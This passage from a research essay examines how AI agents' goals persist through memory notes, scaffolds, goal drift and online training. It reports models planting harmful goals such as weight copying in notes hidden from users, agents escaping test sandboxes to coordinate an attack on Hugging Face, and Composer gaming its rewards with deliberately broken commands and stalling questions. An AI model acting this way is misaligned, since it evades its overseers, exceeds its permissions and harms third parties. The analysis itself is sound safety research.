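The values-only runs come closest to that, because the model had to work out the goal for itself and think of saving it. But some prompts helped it considerably. One published prompt describes an agent that keeps working notes because similar environments recur, which is already a hint to write for later sessions. The search also selected prompts because they worked, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often models with such values would pass on a goal. Das and colleagues present their results as evidence that the behaviour exists, not of how common it is. They also caution that misalignment acquired in training might behave differently.

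### How long the goal lasted

For ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first session and the last. In these sessions, the model could add notes but not delete any. After every ten sessions, the researchers ran the final session eight times to see whether the model still carried out the goal.

In eight of the ten cases, the extra sessions added a lot to the memory. Five of those eight stayed close to the maximum rate through all 100 sessions, which is more than three months for an assistant that someone uses once a day. The maximum is the rate researchers got by planting the note directly. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 each kept a rate of nearly 100% in one scenario, even though the memory had grown by about 58 kilobytes of other notes.

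In the other three cases, which had the most harmful goals in this part of the study, the effect faded. In the case of the agent that copies its weights, the model recognized the note in the eleventh session as an attempt to make a hostile goal persist, and added a warning not to follow it. In another case, the model checked the instruction against its surroundings in the first extra session and flagged it as inconsistent or planted. The model never rejected the third goal outright, but the note had less effect as other notes accumulated around it. Every extra session gives a model another chance to notice that something is wrong, but with only three cases, it's hard to be sure that the effect faded because the goals were harmful.

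Real products could make a goal more or less durable than it was in this experiment. In the session where the model spotted the hostile note, it could only add a warning, but in Claude Code it could have deleted the note. The experiment also loaded the whole memory every time. In Claude Code, a 58-kilobyte index would exceed the limit, and the software would prompt the model to shorten it. The model might then drop the old note, or treat it as important and keep it near the top.

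### When a new model inherits old notes

Developers often replace the model in a system and keep the memory. To imitate this, Das and colleagues had one model write the note and a different one run the second session. For half the pairs they tested, the note worked at least as well on the new model as on the one that wrote it.

Sometimes a model was much more likely to carry out another model's goal than to pass on one of its own. In a scenario about destroying a colleague's work, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the goal in two of eight runs when it had to both write the note and act on it, but in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the note. In the scenario about copying weights, GPT-5.6 Sol went from one run in eight to five when the note came from the weaker GPT-5 Mini. In most pairs with such an increase, the model receiving the note also acted nearly every time when the researchers planted a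 note directly, so the main obstacle had been its reluctance to write one.

A developer could easily miss this if they test a new checkpoint on its own and then connect it to a memory that an older model has been filling for a year.

In the later sessions, agents attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs when they had the opportunity and in 32% when the researchers had removed it, for example by withholding a permission or leaving a monitor on. With clearly harmful goals the difference was smaller, at 69% against 47%. Attempting the action without an opportunity was not especially strategic, since an agent that held the goal and understood it would usually wait for one. These attempts look more like obedience to a standing instruction, though an agent can also misjudge an opportunity.

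In 53% of the successful runs with an explicit goal, the second session's visible answers did not reveal the harmful action to the user. Goals carried over less often when notes were screened before being saved or when the memory tool was removed, but neither measure stopped this completely.

### Notes that nobody asked for

Agents have also left notes for each other outside experiments on memory. Das and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents in separate runs left notes in an internal store of software packages, and later agents read and built on them.

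Das and colleagues see this as an improvised channel that carried goals between sessions. But the later agents were already trying to solve tests of their own, so they may have taken mainly knowledge and methods from the notes, which would have let them do more without changing their goals.

A researcher could test whether memory lengthens a model's own horizon by letting an agent build up notes through months of ordinary work, with no goal planted in any prompt. The researcher would then compare the agent's choices between earlier and later rewards before and after wiping its memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that kind of comparison, with and without accumulated memory, to measure whether agents improve at their tasks. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) argued that researchers could study changes in agents' beliefs and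 values in simple text-based worlds, without waiting for more competent agents.

### How rewriting changes the notes

In many systems, notes change after they are written, unlike those discussed so far. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, an agent's memory builds up duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions. A background job can then read the memory and up to 100 past sessions and produce a new version that merges duplicates and adds new insights. The original stays intact, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

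Rewriting notes can change a goal without anyone intending it. Suppose a user tells an assistant to keep an old interface working until the March release, because two customers still depend on it. One summary leaves out the customers, and the next leaves out the date. The note now reads "keep the old interface working", with no deadline.

If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping the date, the date would survive 20 rewrites only about 36% of the time. An older version of Claude's memory, still available to some businesses, updates its summary every 24 hours, so 20 rewrites could take less than three weeks. This calculation assumes that each summary is based only on the previous one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's background jobs both go back to past conversations, so they might recover the date unless the user has deleted that chat.

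Lam and colleagues call the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarizing "semantic drift". They argue that it is worse than an ordinary retrieval error, which affects one answer, because an error in rewritten memory stays there and later errors build on it. They also describe procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working. Their argument is conceptual, but it fits the description of summarizing in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* as an irreversible step that often loses information. (Distortion also occurs within one long task, when an agent summarizes its own earlier work.)

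Das and colleagues cite two experimental studies in which agents became less safe as merging their memories lost information. They also cite *Memory Contagion* (2026), in which a bias from one session spread to later agents through a shared memory even though the merging lost nothing. These findings concern safety and bias, and do not settle whether rewriting memories tends to make goals longer or shorter.

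Summarizing notes could plausibly make a goal last longer or remove it. A summary that drops a deadline extends the instruction, while one that keeps only the facts and drops the instruction removes the goal. OpenAI designed its new memory system to keep track of time, so that a memory of a planned trip to Singapore becomes a memory of a past trip. If the system handled instructions equally well, it would retire the note about the old interface after the March release.

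Some designs also let notes fade with age. Lam and colleagues describe a rule that gives each note a relevance of

$$f(\tau) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the time since the system last retrieved the note, $\eta$ sets how quickly notes fade and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. In their framework, the system archives or deletes a note once its relevance falls below a threshold. To take some illustrative numbers, with $\eta$ at 30 days, $\kappa$ at 1 and a threshold of 0.1, an unused note lasts about 69 days.

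However, $\tau$ returns to zero whenever the system retrieves the note. If the system retrieves a standing instruction every morning, its relevance never falls below about 0.97, and the rule never deletes it. The rule does delete goals that no session has read for months.

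## What happens to a goal when one task runs through many contexts?

*Building an internal agent* explains that a long job can fill even a context of about a million tokens, and that the agent must then either give up or shrink the contents of its context. Scaffolds can keep the task going in several ways, which differ in what happens to the goal.

### How a scaffold keeps a task going

One way is compaction, in which the scaffold has the model summarize the work so far, drops the full history and continues from the summary. An Anthropic guide for developers also covers memory files and clearing old tool results, such as the contents of a document the model can reopen if needed.

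A scaffold can also end the session and start a new one from files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes such a design ("harness" is another word for scaffold). According to ZhiKe AI's summary, *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, one agent runs once to set up the project and create a progress file. Every later session starts a fresh coding agent, which works on a single feature. No session has the previous one's context, so between sessions the project's goal exists only in text.

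Large jobs often use sub-agents as well. A lead agent hands part of the work to another copy of the model, which has its own context and reports back. If a sub-agent's task is to find the code that reads dates, its context may never include the purpose of the project.

The information about the goal available in the fortieth session therefore depends on the scaffold's design. If the scaffold reloads the original instructions word for word, only the account of progress changes. If it keeps only a summary of them, that summary can omit a deadline or a reason, just as notes between sessions can.

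An agent sometimes stops pursuing a goal too early after one session hands over to the next. According to a summary of Anthropic's post, the company observed later sessions seeing that much of the work existed and wrongly declaring the whole project finished. In another failure, an agent tries to do everything at once, runs out of context and leaves broken, undocumented code for the next session. Poor planning explains this just as well as indifference to the next session does.

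### The length of a task and the length of a goal

Researchers often report a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. This is different from the model's goal horizon, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

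The length of task an agent can complete is a measure of its ability and doesn't show how far ahead its goals extend. An agent may work on a program for eleven days and have no goals about what happens afterward, and a chatbot that answers in two seconds could, in principle, have goals about the next century.

The two lengths are still connected. To finish a three-day task, a model has to do things on the first day that help on the third. Training can reward this directly, either on such tasks or when developers link several sessions into one episode. A scaffold can also keep a deployed model on one task for much longer than any task in its training. A goal of finishing the task then covers a month instead of a day, although nothing in the model has changed.

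### Experiments on goal drift

A long run also gives an agent more opportunity to depart gradually from its assigned goal. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then traded over a series of simulated quarters, with each stock serving only one of the two goals.

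To score drift, the researchers compared a run under pressure with a baseline run without it. If $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal, the score is

$$GD = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}},$$

or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2.

The pressure came from news stories and from emails by stakeholders who favoured the other goal, but it included no direct instruction to switch. With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. When the prompt stressed that this was the "one and only goal", drift nearly disappeared.

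In a harder version, the agent's lasting goal was low emissions, but it had to maximize profit until a set condition was met, such as the fund reaching a certain size, and then switch back. Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after up to 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks. In general, the models were worse at undoing earlier investments than at choosing new ones.

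Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They conclude that models tend to copy patterns of behaviour in their context, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

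If that explanation is right, starting a new context from a short summary should reduce this kind of drift, because the summary contains far fewer examples for the model to copy than the full transcript does.

Menon and colleagues ran the same simulation with newer models, such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All of them showed little or no drift from their goals over 30 quarters of pressure, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

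The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. After a 32-quarter version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others named the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the old investments, so the abandoned goal still affected results.

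A model's own history can have the same effect. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the goal in the standing instructions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. An operator who changes an agent's instructions partway through a long job therefore can't assume the agent will follow the new ones.

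Menon and colleagues got different results when they moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room, so the effect of a bad history seems to depend on the setting. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, a test with an empty context can miss this effect, just as it can miss the effect of inherited notes.

### Does drift make goals longer?

These scores record which stocks an agent buys, not how far ahead it looks. A concern for profit isn't inherently longer-term or shorter-term than a concern for emissions. Most of the drift in the pressure experiments simply replaced one goal with another.

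The test with a temporary goal comes closest to showing a goal lengthen, because some agents kept seeking profit after the end point set in their instructions. Arike and colleagues designed this version to look for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. Such a goal could last indefinitely, because money and access are useful for almost anything and there is no natural point at which to stop pursuing them. But agents that wrongly treated projects as finished made the opposite error, and no experiment here compares how often each happens.

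Drift also makes scheming harder, since a schemer must keep a hidden goal for a long time. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to do this currently limits the risk from deception. Newer models drift less, which weakens that protection.

Arike and colleagues tested only goals that came from prompts. Goals that a model acquired in training might be more stable or less stable. If copying explains the drift, the new goal is in the context and not in the weights.

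### The July 2026 incident

Researchers supplied the misleading history in the drift experiments, but in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, mentioned earlier for the notes that agents left, the agents supplied it to one another. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

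Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string. Many had budgets that let them run for days. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a message board that one agent had improvised. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

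Most of the agents had been given tasks they probably couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. In a longer technical report, OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. A long run gave an agent more time to find the board, whatever the length of its goal.

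The agents soon had a shortcut to the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way, and needlessly spent days on the problem. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

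The work continued as individual runs ended. Ten hours after the board began, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent this successor a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor then coordinated hundreds of agents, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents had set up their own handover files, a lead agent and something like sub-agents, all of which a scaffold normally provides.

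The project also passed from one model to another. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said OpenAI had reported that on July 19 agents running on a different model found the old board and built on the work there. Outside researchers later found a second collection of notes. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on a public German wiki over six weeks.

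OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of the four patterns behind the incident. One agent noted that its task had been a test exercise and that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Another first reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, then continued when a peer wrote "GO" on the board. *When models identify as a swarm* suggests that the idea of belonging to a swarm spread through the agents' messages, because each agent that adopted it wrote more messages like them. Some agents instead called the activity unethical and left.

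### Were the agents working for outcomes beyond their own runs?

The strongest sign of a longer goal is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. They ran experiments that could reveal how the scorer worked but could also ruin their own attempt. In some of these experiments, the information would reach the board only after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. One agent reasoned that it would not see the evidence itself but that sending it would be altruistic.

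An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so at first sight this is a sacrifice for something beyond the episode. The example of the model that leaves a note helps here, with other agents in place of later sessions. Suppose that an experiment lowers the agent's own chance of passing by $c$ and raises the chance of each of $N$ others by $b$. The agent gives another's success a weight of $w$ compared with its own, and puts a value of $g$ on doing what a message asks. It runs the experiment if

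$$N \cdot b \cdot w + g > c.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the experiment helps 300 agents by one percentage point each, so that $Nb = 3$. If $g$ is zero, an agent that gives up a 30% chance of passing must have $w$ above 0.1. An agent that is certain to fail gives up nothing, so any $w$ above zero is enough.

Many of the volunteers were close to that second case. Agents that had seen an answer from the shortcut called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. Others had almost no budget left. Recruiters on the board used this as an argument, telling one hesitant agent that it had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to a risky experiment after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

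Agent 49903, the clearest case of an agent with something to lose, supports the same conclusion. It had invented one type of experiment and planned to run an ambitious version itself. According to a comment on *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, the agent had not seen the shortcut answer, so it still had a chance of passing. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the risk to its own task was above 10% and the likely benefit was small, and called off the experiment.

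Having little to lose can't fully explain why the agents helped, however. An agent with nothing to lose and no interest in the others has no reason to help them, so $w$ or $g$ must have been above zero. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* also cites Cotra as confirming that some agents solved their tasks legitimately, had no fear of being poisoned and still helped. Despair can't explain their help, though they may have given up little by helping.

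The motive could have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In its training records, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply during one training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when agents generalized from training with the tool.

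*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes something more specific, that OpenAI rewarded agents for the results of their whole group. If five agents each receive the total number of correct answers,

$$R_i = r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 + r_5,$$

an agent does best by giving up its own point whenever this earns the others more than one. OpenAI used shared rewards in earlier work on games. For its Dota 2 system, a setting called "team spirit" moved each player's reward between its own result and the team average. OpenAI's accounts of the incident don't say whether it trained these language models in this way, so the proposal remains a guess.

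If the guess is right, the episode extends past the point where an agent submits its own answer, because its actions could still affect the training updates through a teammate's success. Helping teammates would then fall within the incentivized episode in Carlsmith's sense, and ordinary training would reward it. In July, the agents had separate tasks and separate scores, so a habit that was rewarded in training no longer raised an agent's score. As with the two coin-collectors, we can't tell from training alone whether such a model learned to help a team that shares its reward or to care about other agents in general.

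The remaining explanation is obedience, which corresponds to a large $g$. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken assignments on the board as instructions. For 25 of the 100 agents in the motive analysis, the reasons for joining included a direct assignment or a place in a division of labour. *Liquid intelligence* offers a related hypothesis, that a model absorbs another model's text into its own work unless the text conflicts with its current task. If either explanation is right, the longer-lasting goal was stored on the board, as a goal can be stored in a notes file, and each agent only acted on what it read.

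The comment about 49903 describes how to tell obedience from concern for the group. Agents' sacrifices should depend on how much they expected others to gain if they cared about the group, and on instructions and pressure if they were obeying. The record has examples of both. Recruiters and "GO" messages preceded many of the experiments that involved sacrifice, but the earliest volunteers largely acted on their own initiative, and agents sometimes ignored requests to pause or vetoed a peer's proposal.

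Other evidence also suggests that agents can pursue a goal without being instructed to. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes a UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz study in which agents acted to keep other agents from being deleted, although nobody had told them to and doing so could conflict with their task.

None of the three explanations accounts for every case, but together they account for most of what the agents did. A model that was trained to cooperate, considered its run lost and had a peer urging it on would behave much like the typical volunteer. The decisive case would be an agent that gave up a good chance of passing for the sake of others without being asked, and the published accounts contain no clear example.

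Even if the agents really cared about one another, that would not mean their goals extended very far into the future. Most of the runs that stood to benefit were in progress at the same time and would end within days. Agents also very rarely reasoned about hiding from people, though a model with plans for the coming months would have had good reason to do so. These findings rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the reading for the investigators, made errors, and was also one of the models involved.

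The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly attributes the episode to goals that depend on context, such as a strong drive for reward, rather than to one hidden goal that the agents pursue everywhere. This interpretation is only partly reassuring, because Redwood Research argues that unsanctioned coordination could have lasting effects, including on future models, even if the models remain mostly short-sighted. Agents with short-term goals used the board to contribute to a project that outlasted them.

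### What changed with the production scaffold

The agents in the incident ran without the harness and system prompt that OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The company found that this tendency can drop more than 100-fold with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. In preliminary experiments with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding agent, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the plain prompts that OpenAI uses for research models.

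So changing the text and software around a model can alter its behaviour by a factor of 100, with no further training. Codex's instructions encourage the agent to stay within bounds, which may give it a reason to refuse a peer's request. The comparison doesn't show whether the model's goals extend any less far, but it does mean that a developer can't assume a result from one scaffold, whether reassuring or alarming, will hold in another.

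The size of the reduction is also hard to translate into a number of incidents, because these agents did not act independently. If they had, and 700 would have attacked without the production scaffold, about seven would attack with it. But more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, and the board grew from one agent's request for help. A much lower rate per agent might prevent such a board from starting, or it might only delay the first message.

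## Does training on deployment data reward longer-term goals?

Unlike notes and scaffolds, online fine-tuning changes a model's weights after the developer has tested them, so it can change how much the model itself cares about later outcomes. Whether the model comes to care more or less depends mainly on which rewards the training credits to which actions.

### How Cursor trained a model on its users

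One commercial example is Composer, a model that the company Cursor built for its coding tool. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the tool Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trained Composer on live use:

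1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates from those rewards how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to catch any significant regressions.
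5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions of the model in a day. The speed keeps the data "on-policy", meaning the model being updated is the one that produced it. Cursor trains on real users because a person, unlike a computer, can't be simulated closely.

The company ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. With the improved Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

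Cursor had first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

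so the model should stay silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties during training. Cursor was discarding examples in which the model had called a tool (for instance, to read a file) with an invalid command. Discarded examples couldn't count against Composer, so it learned to send broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less.

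Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacks like these are harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That seems right for failures that users notice quickly. But in both hacks, the model avoided an immediate penalty and gave up nothing now for the sake of a later session, so neither suggests a longer horizon.

### How common this is in late 2026

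Developers update the weights of the large chat assistants much less often. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained that a leading model's weights are frozen once it is deployed, so telling it in a chat that it did well does not change them. User feedback can still shape the next version, as in Cursor's loop, but over months instead of hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. The April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

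Businesses can also train models on their own deployment data. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* describes a service, announced in November 2026, that lets customers collect records of their own agents' work and train open-weight models on them, with rewards for outcomes such as whether the agent resolved an issue.

*OpenClaw-RL*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), trains an agent while people use it. A second model reads the user's next message, or the output of a tool, and rates the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral. In tests with simulated users, the agent adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a slower loop that extracts lessons from a deployed model's experience, trains them into the weights and redeploys the model to gather more experience.

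A long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what a network already knew. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main remedies, which are mixing old examples into the new data, restricting changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on, and adding new modules while freezing the old weights. It concludes that fundamental challenges remain. Google's Nested Learning updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart, a researcher at IBM, said in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that this could reduce forgetting but did not solve it. Goodhart also gave a commercial reason for keeping weights fixed: customers trust a system that works today the way it worked yesterday.

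Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. A comparison from November suggests that agents still learn mostly through text in their context. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, through series of related tasks, such as bugs in one code repository. It succeeded 28.8% of the time without learning between tasks. The success rate rose to 49.4% when its context included records of its earlier attempts, and to 51.6% when its weights were trained as well. *Learning on the Job* (2026) likewise finds that agents can learn from deployment feedback without changes to their weights.

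So most developers could still avoid online fine-tuning without losing much, at least on tasks like these. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that they won't want to, because the most valuable information about real work comes from deployment, and labs already use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users.

### Why an action earns nothing from later sessions

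Suppose that a model with weights $\theta$ works through a series of sessions. At step $t$ of session $k$ it is in situation $s_{k,t}$, takes action $a_{k,t}$ and receives reward $r_{k,t}$. A basic policy-gradient method changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_k \sum_t G_{k,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{k,t} \mid s_{k,t}), \qquad G_{k,t} = \sum_{u \ge t} r_{k,u}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes that action more likely. The return $G_{k,t}$ is the total reward from that step to the end of the same session, and it determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages the action.

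Suppose the model does something in session 1 that lowers its reward in that session by $c$ and raises the reward in session 2 by $b$. The action's return includes $-c$ but not $b$, which appears only in the returns for session 2 and multiplies only the gradients of actions taken there. The update therefore discourages the action, however large $b$ is.

One might think that $b$ would still encourage the sacrifice indirectly, since the same weights act in both sessions. On average it doesn't. If the model gets $b$ in session 2 whatever it does there, the contribution of $b$ to the expected update for an action in that session is

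$$b \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 for any weights. If the model has to do something to collect $b$, such as opening a notes file, then training encourages opening notes files. It still gives no credit for having written one.

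The earlier toy problem, in which each day's agent either takes 1 point or passes 10 to the next day's agent, illustrates the effect. Let $p$ be the probability of passing the points on, let $\theta$ be a single weight equal to the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and let $h$ be the points inherited from the previous day. The agent's expected reward today is $h + (1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $-p(1-p)$. This is negative whether $h$ is 0 or 10, so the agent learns to take the point. If training instead credited each action with the rewards from that day and the next, the slope would be $+9p(1-p)$ and the agent would learn to pass the points on.

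Mirtaheri and colleagues used GRPO, which makes the separation even cleaner. The model worked on each task in rounds of 16 parallel attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of its round. All 16 attempts share any advantage carried over from earlier tasks, so it cancels out. The model's weights changed throughout the series, but training never rewarded an attempt for making a later task easier.

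### Rewards that arrive late

The result depends on keeping each session's return separate. One reason for developers not to do so is that the outcome they care about may take time to appear. Composer usually got user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background, with users coming back every few hours or less often to judge the complete result. A single reward would then cover everything the agent did in those hours.

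In other jobs, the result may take months or years. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* mentions starting a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. If a developer trained an agent on the outcomes of lawsuits, the incentivized episode would last as long as a lawsuit. A goal that covered the whole case could be much longer-term than any goal the developer had found in tests before release, even though it would not be a beyond-episode goal in Carlsmith's sense.

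Long delays also make training inefficient. If a reward adds up the results of $n$ similar sessions, its variance is about $n$ times that of a single session, and detecting the effect of one action takes about $n$ times as much data. Even with quick feedback, Cursor found the signal noisy enough to need large batches. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer short windows wherever a quick signal is good enough.

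*OpenClaw-RL* trains live personal assistants on short-term feedback, with a judge voting on each action based on what happens immediately afterwards. The system also excludes some of the model's work from training, including the steps in which it organizes its memory, so an agent gets no direct reward for writing careful notes for next week. Quick feedback can still favour farsighted behaviour if the judge looks ahead, as when a company rewards actions that seem good for its long-term profit.

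### Rewards pooled over a user's sessions

A company might also want credit to cross sessions. Suppose it rewards the assistant for keeping subscribers, or for how well a user's whole month went. The return for an action in session $k$ could then include the total rewards $R$ of the next $m$ sessions,

$$G_k = \sum_{j=0}^{m} \gamma^j R_{k+j},$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 to give later sessions less weight. Take an assistant that spends 1 unit of reward today on tidying a user's files and thereby gains 0.1 in every later session. With $\gamma = 1$, training rewards the tidying if the pool covers more than ten later sessions. Before pooling, the identical action earned a penalty.

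In the earlier example of a model that leaves a note, this kind of training could, by design, raise the weight $w$ the model gives to later sessions. Some of the results would be welcome. But if dependent users keep coming back, the same reward would also favour an assistant that makes users dependent on it.

### Algorithms that connect separate rounds

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* tested which training methods encourage such investments even when nobody asks for them. The stakes were smaller than in the 1-or-10 version. An agent that cooperated lost half a point, and its successor in the next round gained one point. The researchers set every learning algorithm to count only the present reward, so an agent that mostly cooperated failed the test.

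| Training method | Did agents cooperate with later rounds? |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient alone | Almost never |
| Q-learning, ordinary start | Never |
| Q-learning, special start | Mostly, in 10 of 30 runs |
| Population-based training | Often, with large populations and frequent selection |

Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action. When an agent defects for several rounds in a row, its previous action was usually also a defection, which lowers its current reward. Q-learning wrongly attributes that low reward to the current action, so the average for defecting falls. Cooperating then looks about as good, and the agent goes back to it. In the policy-gradient calculation, the part of the reward caused by the previous action averages out to zero.

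The failure lasted through runs of 50,000 steps, but it needed an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round in which the agent inherited the benefit of cooperation. The experiment shows that a supposedly short-sighted algorithm can produce far-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Tab, *OpenClaw-RL* and the GRPO runs by Mirtaheri and colleagues all use policy gradients, so this particular error should matter less for systems like them.

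### Choosing between checkpoints

Population-based training adds a second layer of learning. Many copies of an agent learn in parallel, and at regular intervals the software overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Even when each copy's own algorithm is completely short-sighted, selection favours a copy that has invested in its own future, because it scores better later.

The effect appeared even when selection took place after every step. A copy that switches from cooperating to defecting does best for one step, so the software duplicates it. On the next step, its earlier defection lowers its reward, so it does worst and the software overwrites it. When the researchers replaced the selection step with one that optimized the sum of rewards over a set number of rounds, agents cooperated only if the sum covered more than one round.

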